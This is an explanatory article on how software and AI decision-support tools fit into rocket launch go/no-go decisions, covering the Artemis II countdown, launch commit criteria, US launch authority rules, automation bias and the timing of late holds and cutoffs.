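# AI decision support for rocket launch go/no-go calls: who decides, how people override the software, and how it is tested

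## What a go/no-go decision is and where software enters it

A go/no-go decision in spaceflight is the choice between continuing a countdown and stopping it. A launch team makes this choice several times before liftoff, and the rocket flies only if the answer is "go" every time. The team has limited time, because a rocket can usually reach its intended path only if it launches within a certain period.

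Software has run the last minutes of NASA's countdowns since the Space Shuttle. Engineers are now building tools that learn from data instead of following rules people wrote, and some could inform the go/no-go decision itself. Software that informs or recommends a decision without making it is called a decision support tool. Few people have studied learned tools of this sort in launch control. Much of what researchers know about how operators treat automated advice comes from aviation, missile planning and other control rooms, so it applies to launches only by analogy.

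### The last hours of a countdown

Artemis II, the NASA mission that carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, is a convenient example because NASA published both its countdown plan and a log of launch day. The planned countdown starts about two days before liftoff and uses two clocks (NASA, 2026). "L minus" time is the actual time left until the planned liftoff. "T minus" time marks the place in a scripted sequence of events. During a hold, which is a pause from which the countdown can resume, the T clock stops while the L clock keeps running. Planners schedule several holds to leave room for late work and to make liftoff happen at a precise moment.

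The first big decision on launch day was whether to fill the tanks. Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, the launch director, gave the "go" at 7:33 a.m. on 1 April, according to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026). The launch director gives final approval to launch; current US licensing rules call this position the mission director. Teams first chilled the pipes so that the supercold liquid oxygen and hydrogen would not shock the metal. They then filled the tanks, slowly at first and then fast, and kept replacing whatever boiled off. By 12:51 p.m. every stage was full, and the countdown went into a planned 70-minute hold. The astronauts were boarding by 2:31 p.m.

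Two faults turned up late in the afternoon. At about 5 p.m. the Eastern Range, the military organisation that runs the Florida launch range, had trouble communicating with the flight termination system. That system lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course, and the launch was "no-go" without assurance that it would work. Engineers devised and ran a check of the equipment and had cleared the problem by 5:15. Then a battery in the launch abort system, which pulls the crew away from a failing rocket, read hotter than engineers expected. They concluded that the instrument was probably wrong and the battery fine. Comparing numbers with limits would not have been enough to clear either fault, because engineers had to devise a test for the first and decide whether to believe a sensor for the second.

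At 6:19 p.m. the team extended the last hold to finish its preparations. Blackwell-Thompson then held the go/no-go poll, the roll call in which each responsible position reports whether it is ready to launch. Every position answered "go". By 6:25 control had passed to the launch sequencer, the software that runs the last minutes of the countdown and stops it if a measurement goes outside its limits. NASA calls it the ground launch sequencer. It took the rocket through tank pressurisation and the switch to internal power. Under the plan, it hands over to a second automatic program on the rocket's flight computer 30 seconds before liftoff, and the main engines start 6.36 seconds before liftoff. The boosters lit at 6:35 p.m., eleven minutes after Artemis II's launch window opened that day.

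### Criteria, windows and scrubs

Launch commit criteria are the written conditions that must all hold before a launch may proceed. Many are ranges for temperatures, pressures and other readings on the vehicle. Alex Pandelos, who operated the sequencer for Artemis I in 2022, described them to NASA's Danielle Sempsrott as "those measurements that show what the safe ranges for launch are".

Others concern the weather, and NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* (2026) gives several examples. The rocket could not launch if the temperature at two heights, 132.5 and 257.5 feet, stayed above 94.5 degrees Fahrenheit for 30 consecutive minutes. The limit on peak wind rose with height, from 29 knots to 39. After lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, the team had to wait 30 minutes unless certain conditions on cloud distance and electric fields were met. Such rules matter even when no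 storms are in sight, because a rocket can set off lightning by itself. Kathy Winters, a launch weather officer (the forecaster who judges whether the weather meets the criteria), explained to Kimmons in *Go for launch* that clouds may already hold an electrical field and that the exhaust trail gives it a conductive path to the ground.

The list leaves room for judgment. Several weather rules have exceptions, and if forecasters see a hazard that no rule covers, they report it to the launch director, who determines whether it matters. Forecasts are separate from these rules. When NASA called the weather "90% go" on the afternoon of the Artemis II launch, it was giving the odds for that evening. The *Launch Forecast FAQs* from Space Launch Delta 45, the Space Force unit at Cape Canaveral, define the number behind such forecasts as the probability that a weather rule will be broken during the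 launch window. During the countdown, the officers look at actual conditions and report any violation.

A launch window is the period within which liftoff must happen. Artemis II had a two-hour window on each of the first six evenings of April, and News4JAX's *Historic Artemis moon mission must blast off during narrow launch window* (2026) listed the next one for 30 April. A team that can't launch before the window closes has to scrub, or call off the attempt for the day, and it can't always try again the next evening. Starlust's *What happens if Artemis II launch is scrubbed tonight* (2026) quoted a NASA official who expected at most four attempts in the six days, with gaps of 24 or 48 hours between them, partly because tanker trucks had to bring more liquid oxygen.

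A stop late in the countdown is called a cutoff, and the clock cannot simply resume after it. Under the Space Shuttle's rules, in NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, no hold was possible in the last 31 seconds before liftoff. If someone pressed a hold switch during that time, the sequencer treated it as a cutoff.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false go is a decision, or a tool's advice, to launch when the launch should have been stopped. In 1987 an Atlas-Centaur rocket took off from Cape Canaveral into thick, highly electrified cloud. Lightning wrecked its guidance system and the rocket began to veer off course, so the range had to destroy it. Forecasters' strict weather rules at the Cape go back to that accident (IPS News, *The Air Force weather team that keeps canceling your rocket launches*). A year earlier NASA had launched the Shuttle *Challenger* on a very cold morning, and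 seven people died. KEDT (2026) linked the temperature limits for Artemis II to that disaster.

A false no-go is the opposite error, a decision or advice to stop when the launch would have been safe. NASA probably made one on 29 August 2022, at the first attempt to launch Artemis I. A small flow of liquid hydrogen has to chill the engines before ignition, and a sensor on the line to engine three showed a temperature too warm to satisfy the launch rule. Other sensors suggested that the hydrogen was flowing normally. *EGS Integration Console engineers review Artemis I campaign* (Sloss, 2023) reports that the team sent all of the flow through engine three, but the reading still did not fall as far as it should have, and they scrubbed the launch. Describing the later review, Phil Weber, the lead launch project engineer, said that "we were probably OK, but we didn't know that" during the attempt.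 NASA then replaced the rule with a simpler one.

Even in this case, the rocket might well have stayed on the ground with a perfect sensor. Two minutes before the launch window opened, LightningCast, an AI model that uses satellite images to estimate the chance of lightning in the next hour, put that chance near Kennedy Space Center at almost 60%. Within 40 minutes, a satellite had detected lightning, according to *LightningCast and Cape Canaveral* from CIMSS, the weather-satellite institute that developed the model with the US weather agency NOAA. False no-gos are hard to count because keeping a rocket on the pad leaves people arguing over data about whether it should have flown, without the clear answer an explosion would give.

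A false go can destroy the vehicle and kill people, while a false no-go delays the launch by a day or a month and costs money. Older estimates for a single scrub at Cape Canaveral range from $150,000 to more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a rocket costs a thousand times as much as a scrub. Stopping is then the cheaper choice whenever the chance of losing the rocket is above roughly one in a thousand, so a team that reasons this way will stop many launches that would have gone well. NASA describes its weather criteria as "broadly conservative".

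Conservative limits can still delay a launch unnecessarily, and stricter limits do so more often. During fuelling for Artemis I, leaking hydrogen gas repeatedly exceeded the 4% limit in a small cavity where the ground pipes meet the rocket. Engineers then found tests from 2011 that one of them believed proved the gas would not burn in such a space below about 16%, and NASA raised the limit to 10%. By November, the rules allowed a reading of 6%, which would have exceeded the limit in early September.

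### Four jobs for software

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work that machines can take over from people into four classes: gathering data, interpreting it, recommending what to do, and acting. A system may fully automate one of these jobs and leave the others to people, so calling a launch "automated" does not specify which jobs the software does.

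Gathering data is the least controversial job for software. According to NASA's Anna Heiney, the rocket, spacecraft and ground equipment for Artemis I were together expected to produce about 100 megabytes of data per second. A launch control system processes this data and delivers it to the team in real time.

One example of software that helps with interpretation is a Shuttle-era program built at Kennedy Space Center by Semmel, Davis and colleagues and described in *Launch Commit Criteria Monitoring Agent* (2005). It monitored the stream of measurements and alerted engineers when a reading approached or broke a launch commit criterion. The team reported that it detected such violations in a simulated playback of data, which is a weaker test than a live countdown.

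The same program comes closest to the third job, recommending, because it also led engineers through troubleshooting procedures after something had gone wrong. It advised them on the next step in finding a fault, not on whether to launch. At NASA, engineers at what the agency calls the integration console make the final technical recommendation for launch.

The launch sequencer acts on the countdown directly. Under the Shuttle rules, it interrupted the countdown by itself if a monitored measurement went out of tolerance. Its Artemis successor checks hundreds of measurements at once, and NASA made it responsible for nearly all of the launch commit criteria in the final phases of the countdown. The sequencer can stop a launch that everyone in the room wants, but it starts its work only after people have polled "go". This arrangement makes sense given the consequences described above, because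 the result of stopping a good launch is a scrub, and people still make the earlier decision to fly.

A second way of describing automation looks at where the person stands. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, distinguish three arrangements:

- With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it, and the person has time to evaluate what the machine proposes.
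- With a human on the loop, the machine acts independently while a person receives status updates and can give it guidance. This suits work in which people may be too slow to approve each step.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions.

A single countdown moves along this scale. People are in the loop for fuelling, because no propellant flows until the launch director says "go". They are on the loop once the sequencer takes over, because it issues commands without waiting for approval, though the team can still call for a stop. The last few seconds come close to the third arrangement, regardless of the formal rules. On the Shuttle, the software would normally have reacted to a fault before somebody could notice it, call it out and wait for the sequencer's operator to throw a switch.

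### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The sequencer is old technology. NASA described the Shuttle version as fully automated in a requirements document whose number dates from 1982. It worked on fixed rules. An engineer wrote down a limit, and the program compared each measurement with it. In a podcast that NASA (2026) released in May, Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief data and AI officer, contrasted handwritten rules with AI, by which he meant software that learns patterns from examples. He added that AI was not really making decisions at the agency at that time. This is consistent with the sequencer stopping countdowns automatically, because the sequencer follows handwritten rules and so is not AI in his sense.

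An engineer deciding whether to trust a fixed-rule stop can name the sensor and the limit that caused it. But a fixed-rule program catches only the problems somebody wrote rules for, and one bad sensor can trigger a false stop. A learned model can detect patterns across many measurements that no single limit would reveal, but it depends on its examples, and real launch faults are too rare to supply many, so researchers simulate them. *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026) describes a model that learned to identify faults from a computer replica of a rocket's propulsion system. The paper covers 101 fault settings over three phases of launch, up from 20 settings in earlier work, and reports that some faults were not always detectable, depending on their strength, duration and timing.

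That model is research. The Aerospace Corporation's *Keeping Pace with a Rapidly Evolving Launch Landscape* describes a tool closer to daily use. In the company's operations centre, which supports launches, engineers can build models that predict whether a reading is heading for an unacceptable value and send an alert. They can also ask the system questions in ordinary language.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have so far entered this work mostly as tools for looking up information and taking notes. Becker reports in *1ROPS and the Generative AI Challenge* that around the end of 2024 a team from the squadron that operates the Eastern Range reached the final of a Space Force competition with two tools. One answers questions about launches from a curated database, and the other transcribes the voice channels live. Reaching the final does not mean that either tool is in service.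 In *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, Wang and Delgado present an assistant that searches flight rules and fault records for the engineers who look after the flight software of Orion, the Artemis crew capsule. These engineers evaluate missions rather than control launches. *Development and Evaluation of a Chatbot to Support Pre-Mission Planning* describes a similar tool, initially tested in a simulated setting, for a centre that coordinates launches and re-entries.

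Rising launch rates are creating pressure to use more AI. Cape Canaveral launched 36 rockets in 2021 and 110 in 2025, and the Space Force projects that the Cape and its Californian base together could launch as many as 3,000 a year by 2036, according to Defense One's *With launches slated to grow a hundredfold, Space Force seeks more sites* (2026). Colonel Douglas Oltmer, who commands the weather squadron at the Cape, told Defense One that his people would have to use AI tools "a lot more than we're doing now". In its planning document, the Space Force promises "the primacy of human judgment for critical decisions".

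Whether human judgment continues to come first depends partly on what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of checking other available information. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not report it, as when an engineer overlooks a rising pressure reading because no alarm has sounded. In a commission error, a person follows the tool's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. The Artemis I team would have come close to a commission error if they had scrubbed because of the engine-three reading alone, without looking at the sensors that contradicted it. In a countdown, omission errors tend to lead to a false go, because people take the absence of a warning to mean they can launch. A commission error can lead to either a lost rocket or a needless scrub.

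## Who may say go and who may say no-go

The harm bad advice can do in a countdown depends partly on who receives it. A person with the authority to stop the countdown can scrub a launch over a false warning without asking anyone else, while a specialist without that authority has to persuade someone who has it. In the United States, federal regulators, the Space Force and the launch company share this authority, and the split depends on who is buying the launch.

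Commercial companies launch under a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Launches by or for the US government need no licence, although an agency may buy a licensed launch if it can accept more risk and does not plan to control the operation closely. The Space Force explains this difference in a 2018 instruction that also lists the powers of each position on launch day. Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that runs the Florida and California ranges, changed several of those powers in June through its *Guidance Memorandum to AFSPCI 13-610, Launch & Range Operations* (2026).

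The title "mission director" means different things in the two systems. In the licensing rules, it means the company's launch director. In a government launch, the Space Force uses it for the official who leads the rocket and satellite teams through the countdown on behalf of the agency responsible for the mission. "Government mission director" refers to that official below.

### The launch director and the safety official

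As of 13 August 2026, *System safety program* (section 450.103 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires a company to designate one position with responsibility for conducting the launch safely and authority to give final approval to proceed. The company must also designate a safety official with direct access to the launch director. The official may examine every part of the company's ground and flight safety operations, independently monitors whether the company is following its safety procedures and the licensing requirements, and tells the launch director about possible problems.

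Section 450.103 requires the launch director to "ensure that all of the safety official's concerns are addressed", but it gives the official no explicit power to stop a launch. An open concern should block final approval, so the official can in effect delay the launch by raising one. But the section does not define "addressed". If the official worries that the wind could carry debris towards a town, the launch director might order a new calculation or explain why the old one was good enough. The official could remain unconvinced in either case, and the section does not require the official's consent.

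The launch director can't approve a launch merely because everyone in the room supports it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements* include numerical limits on the danger to the public from debris, toxic gas and blast waves. A company may start a flight only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 0.0001, which would mean an average of one casualty in ten thousand launches at that limit. The chance of a casualty must also be at most one in a million for any individual member of the public. (People working at neighbouring launch sites come under looser limits.)

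Companies have to settle the chain of approval well before launch day. A licence application must describe who communicates with whom, and who can approve what, in every public safety decision. This covers outside organisations as well as the company's own staff. If a company wanted software to approve part of such a decision, it would presumably have to describe that too.

### Range safety and the range commander

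A Space Force range has its own chain of command. At the top is the commander of the Space Launch Delta, the unit that runs the range. For government launches, the main positions have these powers:

| Position | Contribution to a "go" | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Range commander | Makes the launch decision and accepts the risk | Withholds approval |
| Government mission director | Determines whether the rocket and satellite are "go" | Declares them "no-go" |
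| Chief of safety | Assesses risks and makes recommendations | Advises the commander against launching |
| Range operations commander | Reports whether the range is ready and passes on the final "range green" | Holds the count for safety or launch agency requirements |
| Mission flight control officer | Recommends "green" or "red" for flight control | Holds the count when a range safety constraint is violated |
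| Launch weather officer | Reports the weather as "green" or "red" | Calls a hold for a weather violation or the loss of mandatory weather equipment |

Before June 2026, the government mission director gave the range commander a go/no-go recommendation. Space Systems Command then changed the wording so that the mission director "determines" whether the rocket and satellite are go. On paper, this makes the mission director's "no-go" a decision rather than advice, but a "go" still isn't enough to launch the rocket because the commander holds that authority.

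The same memorandum deleted a table that had shown which positions were mandatory for each kind of launch. Each range commander now has to identify and document the mandatory positions, and can do so in advance for a whole type of launch. The people who must agree to a launch therefore vary by range and rocket, so a designer who wants to know where a tool would fit has to start from the commander's list.

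The mission flight control officer would trigger the flight termination system in flight. Under Space Systems Command's launch and range safety instruction (2022), this officer also decides before liftoff whether the launch can go ahead "from a flight control perspective", based on whether the range's tracking and command equipment meets the minimum safety requirements. The Eastern Range's trouble communicating with the flight termination system on Artemis II was a problem of this sort. The officer can also tighten the requirements during the countdown by declaring optional equipment mandatory.

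Besides tracking, range safety officials enforce criteria on lightning, wind and debris, toxic gas, blast, collisions with objects in orbit, and ships or aircraft in the danger area. According to Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022), the range's safety office gives its own final approval to launch. The chief of safety, who runs that office, formally advises the commander on launch day, but the office must suspend government operations that don't comply with the manual.

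In a licensed launch, a range representative reports "green" or "red" to the company. The range commander does not approve the mission as a whole, but can stop the launch if the range is not ready to support it, under the terms of the company's agreement with the range. The FAA can also prohibit or suspend the launch immediately if it finds a danger to public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. Neither the range nor the FAA can order the company to launch.

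Information may pass through several people before it reaches somebody who can stop the launch. The 30th Space Wing's *Launch Support Team Process* (2021) describes one such route at Vandenberg, the Californian base. Security forces check the areas where falling debris could land and compare the people they find with a list. They report any discrepancy to the chief of the launch support team, who reports to the flight control officer or range safety manager. That person takes unresolved problems with clearing the land to the launch decision authority. The support team chief also answers a final communications poll. If a tool spotted an unexpected car in a camera image, its warning would start at the beginning of this route and would reach somebody who could stop the launch only if each person passed it on.

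### The launch weather officer

The launch weather officer can't authorise a launch but can stop one. The Space Force makes this officer the single point of contact for weather. The officer calls a hold if conditions violate a weather criterion or if a mandatory weather instrument becomes unavailable. A missing instrument requires a hold even under a clear sky, because the team can't confirm that the criteria are met without its data.

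Weather officers begin preparing launch forecasts three or four days ahead, according to Space Launch Delta 45's *Weather Support* (2025). A bad forecast doesn't stop the countdown by itself, and a launch director may reasonably continue in the hope of a gap between storms.

The same squadron has less authority during hurricanes. It recommends an alert level, but the range commander and the director of Kennedy Space Center declare the level for their own areas. A developer building software for these forecasters would need to know whether it was meant to support this advisory role or their power to interrupt operations in another emergency, because the same coloured warning could lead to either a discussion or a stopped countdown.

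The lightning criteria apply to every rocket that launches from the Eastern Range, but a military weather officer is mandatory only for government launches. For licensed launches, the Space Force provides one when the company asks. Under the 2018 instruction, companies that did not ask were expected to arrange their own weather support. In that case, the person reading a weather tool might work for the company that wants to launch. This makes the forecaster less independent of the launch schedule, though it doesn't make their judgment worse.

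### The chief engineer and the customer

SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide* (2025) lists the five positions that have direct input into the decision to launch a Falcon rocket. The chief engineer, mission manager and launch director work for SpaceX, while the range operations commander and an operations safety manager work for the range. The list does not show which of the five can stop the count alone.

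The chief engineer's place on the list gives technical judgment direct input into the decision, as the integration console does at NASA. Specialists in individual systems have less direct input. The organisation chart in an earlier edition of SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide*, from April 2020, included positions for propulsion, avionics and software, but none of these appeared on the guide's list of people with direct input. If a tool warned the propulsion specialist about an engine, somebody more senior would probably have to pass the warning on before it affected the decision.

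SpaceX's customers also have a launch director, who represents the satellite's owner and coordinates the countdown with SpaceX's mission manager, either alongside them or from a control room next door. The customer's launch director isn't one of the five people with direct input into the decision, so the mission manager relays any concerns about the satellite. Government customers have much more authority when they run the launch under Space Force rules, because the government mission director can declare the rocket or satellite "no-go".

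Getting everyone's agreement starts before the countdown's final poll. SpaceX holds a launch readiness review the day before launch to seek agreement from the range and the FAA. The Space Force requires a similar review for government, test and licensed launches. The recommended items include open technical problems, the weather forecast and safety waivers, and senior officials certify that they are ready to proceed. These reviews let people object while there is still time to investigate, and they are a natural point for a tool's developers to present its known faults.

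### Why one "no-go" is enough

The all-must-agree rule follows from how these powers fit together. The weather officer's "green" covers only the weather, and the flight control officer's "green" covers only the range's ability to control the flight. Neither can make up for a fault in the other's area. If *n* required positions each answer 1 for "go" and 0 for "no-go", the launch can proceed only if

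*g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ = 1.

A single no-go makes the overall decision no-go, however many people say go. Under majority voting, nine people who know nothing about lightning could outvote the one who does.

That rule covers only required positions. An engineer who raises a concern without holding one cannot stop the launch alone, and neither can the licensed company's safety official, at least under section 450.103. They have to get someone with authority to act. A hold may be lifted if the person who called it finds that the problem has gone away, or if an authorised person grants a waiver. When a company asks for relief from the FAA's safety rules at a Space Force range, the FAA and the range's safety office review the request together, and neither may overrule the other's refusal.

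Each additional person or tool with the power to stop a launch makes a false no-go more likely. In an invented example, ten required positions each have a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe launch, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them stops it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Adding a tool with a 5% false alarm rate and the same power to stop the launch raises that to about 14.1%. Any useful tool has some false alarms, and when a launch needs a unanimous go, each one stops the launch unless somebody is allowed to dismiss it.

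The benefit is that several people can catch the same fault. If two engineers check an engine independently and each would miss a particular problem 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they add an independent tool that misses it 5% of the time, all three will miss it 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000.

That calculation depends on the two engineers' checks being independent. If both engineers stop making their own checks and repeat what the tool displays, the team will miss the problem as often as the tool does, which is 5% of the time. That is five times as often as before, even though the tool is better than either engineer alone. Two people would still answer "go" in the poll, but both answers would rest on the same check by the tool.

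Most positions in a poll don't overlap this much. The range operations commander doesn't check the satellite's battery, and the chief engineer doesn't judge the electric field in a cloud. A poll of fifteen people may include only one or two who could notice a given fault. Counting the positions therefore overstates how well the hierarchy protects against a false go.

### A tool as adviser, voter or veto

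None of the position lists above includes a decision support tool, so any place for one in the hierarchy is hypothetical. The simplest arrangement is to let it advise one person. The tool would have no authority of its own, but it could influence any decision that person is authorized to make.

If a weather tool wrongly warns of lightning and the weather officer believes it, the officer can call a hold, and the team may lose its launch window. If the tool wrongly shows safe conditions and the officer believes it, there may be nobody else in the poll whose job is to correct the mistake. Requiring a unanimous "go" gives little protection here because everyone else is voting on something else. Independent evidence is therefore more important when the software advises a lone specialist than when it advises one of several people watching the same system.

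A tool that advises the launch director raises a different problem. The specialists have already looked at their own data by the final poll, so a summary of the whole countdown might add little except a reason to discount one of the specialists. If the safety official is worried about a reading and the tool estimates that the risk is low, Section 450.103 does not settle whether the launch director has "addressed" the concern by pointing to the estimate. The launch director would have a stronger case if the official had seen the same estimate, could examine how the software produced it and had a chance to object.

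Under the unanimous rule, a tool with a vote either has a veto or is an adviser. If the team needs the tool's "go", its "no-go" stops the launch, so it has a veto. If the team may launch despite the tool's "no-go", the tool is an adviser whose advice everybody hears over the voice channel. Having a person read out the tool's answer changes nothing unless that person may give a different answer from the one on the screen.

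A tool with a vote could also fail to produce a result, because its data feed might drop out or the readings might be unlike any in its training examples. A required position that hasn't reported is not "go", so a crashed program would hold the countdown. The Space Force already handles this problem for ordinary equipment by designating some instruments as mandatory, and range planners could do the same with software. If they listed a lightning model as mandatory, an outage would be a reason to hold. Otherwise, the weather officer could carry on with radar and field measurements, but the team would have to be sure that he or she still knew how to work without the model.

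Software with a formal veto over a launch does more than support a decision. Launch sequencers already have this veto. On SpaceX's Falcon 9, software makes an even later check, and it controls both the final "go" and the final "no-go" after people have approved the launch. The engines start about three seconds before liftoff while clamps hold the rocket down, and the flight computer checks whether the engines have reached full power properly. The system releases the clamps if the engines meet the criteria and shuts the engines down if it detects anything abnormal.

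The flight computer's authority to stop a launch is a strong precedent for automatic stops based on engineering limits, but a weak one for vetoes by learned models. The flight computer makes a narrow check on engines that are already running, when there is no time for discussion. A learned model might return a no-go twenty minutes earlier because of a pattern that no engineer can explain. The Artemis II team had time to decide that a hot battery reading probably came from a bad sensor. If a model with a veto had classified the reading as a real fault, the team would have needed someone with the authority to overrule it and enough evidence to justify doing so before the launch window closed.

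A veto by itself can't cause a false go in the simple product above, because another factor can only turn a 1 into a 0. But people's response to the veto can cause one. An engineer might check less carefully, assuming the software would stop a bad launch, and management might later remove a person from the poll for the same reason. The protection comes from adding the software to the existing checks, and much of it is lost if the software replaces them.

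### When software replaces a position

The ranges have already replaced a person with an automated system in flight safety. Traditionally, the mission flight control officer watches the rocket's track and sends any destruct command from the ground. With an autonomous flight safety system, the rocket carries equipment that can end the flight without that command. The Space Force's instruction requires a flight control officer for rockets that depend on a ground command, but not for autonomous ones.

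The change affects the countdown as well as the flight, because that officer could also hold the count. The 2018 table, which is no longer in force, shows that automating one task can change who has authority over another. Under it, the range commander made the launch decision for commercial rockets with traditional destruct systems but not for those with autonomous ones, for which the commander only had to designate someone to report whether the range was ready.

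SpaceX's published lists of people with direct input also changed. In 2020 they included the flight control officer or flight safety officer. By 2025 they named the range operations commander instead. SpaceX gives no reason for the change, but it fits the move towards autonomous systems.

The Space Force still requires a government representative who can monitor the autonomous system's status until liftoff and who has a voice link to the launch company to call for a hold. The representative checks that the system is ready to protect the public. This is a smaller job than the flight control officer's, which also included preparing to judge the flight.

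That judgment covered situations outside the written limits. Space Systems Command wants mission rules to account for obviously erratic flight that the officer considers dangerous, even if the rocket has not broken the destruct criteria. For an autonomous system, the range's safety office provides data files that implement the mission rules and destruct criteria. Engineers therefore have to define dangerous behaviour in advance, and nobody on the ground can make an exception during the flight. But the system doesn't depend on a person reacting quickly or on a radio command reaching the rocket.

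A launch company could follow the same pattern with go/no-go advice by converting as much of a specialist's judgment as possible into tested criteria and keeping a person who can call a hold if the software isn't fit for use. But flight safety is unusually well suited to this approach, because engineers can calculate where debris would fall and draw limits around populated areas. It is harder to write criteria for deciding whether an odd temperature comes from a failing engine or a failing sensor.

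### What the rules require of software

The licensing rules on risk limits, the safety organisation and flight hazards do not mention artificial intelligence, and the Space Force's descriptions of launch-day positions do not either. More general requirements could still apply to an AI tool, depending on what it does.

Companies must analyse flight hazards in detail if they can't meet the public risk limits by keeping the danger physically contained, allowing for the wind or aborting the flight. Under section 450.109, the analysis has to include hazards from software, human factors, faulty procedures and any interaction between them. For example, software and human factors would interact if a weather officer trusted a mistaken "green" display. The company would have to show by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that its precautions made serious harm to the public extremely unlikely.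 A further section, 450.141, covers hazards from computing systems and software.

These requirements protect the public, but a tool can make expensive mistakes without endangering anyone outside the launch site. A model could wrongly clear a faulty satellite, which might ruin the mission even if the rocket stayed on course, or it could stop every third launch for no reason, which would be very expensive. Companies have their own strong reasons to avoid both outcomes, but the public risk limits would not require them to.

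A company that used a learned model to calculate the public risk itself would face a stricter test. The calculation must use accurate data, be statistically valid, and either agree with benchmarks such as earlier accidents and tests or err on the cautious side. These requirements would be hard to meet with a model trained mostly on simulated failures.

Section 450.103 also requires the company to track the versions of all safety-critical systems and document which version it uses for each licensed launch. For a learned model, the version would sensibly include its training as well as its code, because retraining can change the advice without changing the code. The company must also compare data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again.

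The Space Force has more specific rules for software that helps to control a rocket in flight. The range's safety office must approve the software in traditional command-destruct systems before production. New ground equipment for flight safety normally has to run alongside the old equipment during real operations before the range relies on it. A company that supplies ground equipment for an autonomous system may not change that equipment between the final validation and the end of the range's responsibility for the flight, unless the safety office agrees. These rules cover flight safety systems and would not automatically apply to a tool that advises a launch director. If a range did extend them to such a tool, engineers would have to freeze a learned model before its final validation and could not let it keep learning during the countdown.

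## Stopping a countdown as time runs out

Stopping a countdown ten minutes before liftoff usually delays the launch, but stopping it ten seconds before liftoff ends the attempt. A stop that late works only if somebody notices the problem, decides what to do and acts within those ten seconds. NASA's written rules for the Space Shuttle, which date from the 1990s, set out who could still stop the count at each point. The Artemis rules follow the same pattern with different times.

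### Holds and cutoffs on the Shuttle

NASA's launch commit criteria put different people in charge of holds and cutoffs. The NASA test director managed the countdown clock, so anyone who wanted a hold had to ask the test director aloud. The launch sequencer operator controlled the cutoff switch and took all spoken requests for a cutoff. Both holds and cutoffs were available once the sequencer started at T-9 minutes, so a team member who saw a problem had to know which to request and from whom.

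The test director, the integration console, and a position for range safety and cargo also had hold switches. When somebody pressed one, the sequencer continued to the next fixed hold point before stopping the clock. The hold points were at T-9 minutes, 7 minutes 30 seconds, 5 minutes, 4 minutes, 2 minutes 55 seconds, 1 minute 57 seconds and 31 seconds. Each came just before a step that changed the state of the vehicle, such as pulling back the crew's access arm or pressurising a tank. If somebody pressed a hold switch just after the 7:30 point, the countdown ran for almost another two and a half minutes before it paused.

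The last hold point was at T-31 seconds, just before the Shuttle's onboard computers took over the countdown. After that, the team could not ask the test director for a hold, and the sequencer treated any hold switch as a cutoff. The range safety switch stopped working at T-10 seconds, so a range safety officer who saw a problem after that would have had to ask the sequencer operator by voice for a cutoff. The operator kept the cutoff switch until the solid boosters ignited, after which nobody could stop the launch because a burning solid booster can't be shut down.

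The operator's job was to act on a request without judging it. The rules called for a manual cutoff "as a positive response to a verbal request" from the launch team and included no step for asking the engineer whether they were sure. One specialist's call could therefore end the attempt in the last half-minute.

The sequencer could also stop the count by itself at any time after it started. On flights that carried an Inertial Upper Stage, a booster that pushed satellites into higher orbits, NASA could link the computers monitoring that booster to the sequencer. A bad reading from the booster would then stop the count automatically, but only if it came before T-10 seconds.

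### Pausing and starting again on Artemis II

For Artemis II, NASA published the launch team's options in the last ten minutes. They depended on when the clock stopped:

| Point in the countdown | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| At T-6 minutes | Hold until only six minutes of the launch window remained |
| Between T-6 minutes and T-1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to three minutes and resume, or go back to T-10 minutes if it needed longer |
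| After T-1 minute 30 seconds, before the rocket's own sequencer took over | Go back to T-10 minutes and try again, if the window allowed |
| After the rocket's own sequencer took over at T-30 seconds | End the attempt for that day |

The Artemis team's last chance to pause and resume the countdown came 59 seconds earlier than a Shuttle team's. For most of the next minute, though, it could stop and still launch that evening by repeating the last part of the countdown. The two-hour window opened at 6:24 p.m., so a repeated countdown had to start from T-10 minutes by 8:14. Early in the window, a stop at T-80 seconds would only have delayed the launch, but near the end it would have forced a scrub.

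### The latest useful warning

A warning can reach the screen before liftoff and still be too late for a person to use. Suppose the team has to stop the count *D* seconds before liftoff to prevent some dangerous event. If the steps between the reading and the cutoff take *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the latest useful reading comes at

*T* = *D* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ seconds before liftoff.

The times below are invented, but they show how quickly the seconds add up. In the first case, an engineer compares one number with one limit. In the second, the engineer must compare several readings before deciding.

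| Step | One number, one limit | Several readings to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The reading reaches the screen | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The engineer notices it | 1 s | 2 s |
| The engineer decides | 1 s | 10 s |
| The engineer calls for a cutoff | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| The operator hears the call and presses the button | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 5 s | 16 s |

The Shuttle's main engines started just under seven seconds before liftoff. To stop the count before engine start, the team would need the reading by about T-12 seconds in the simple case and T-23 in the harder one. If the team wanted a hold instead of a cutoff, the sequencer had to receive the signal before T-31, so the team would need the reading by about T-36 in the simple case and T-47 in the harder one.

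Relying on average times makes a late stop look safer than it is. If the simple case takes five seconds on average, the team has only about an even chance of stopping in time when a reading arrives at exactly T-12. If the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, the team would need another 2.5 seconds to succeed 95% of the time, which moves the limit to about T-14.5.

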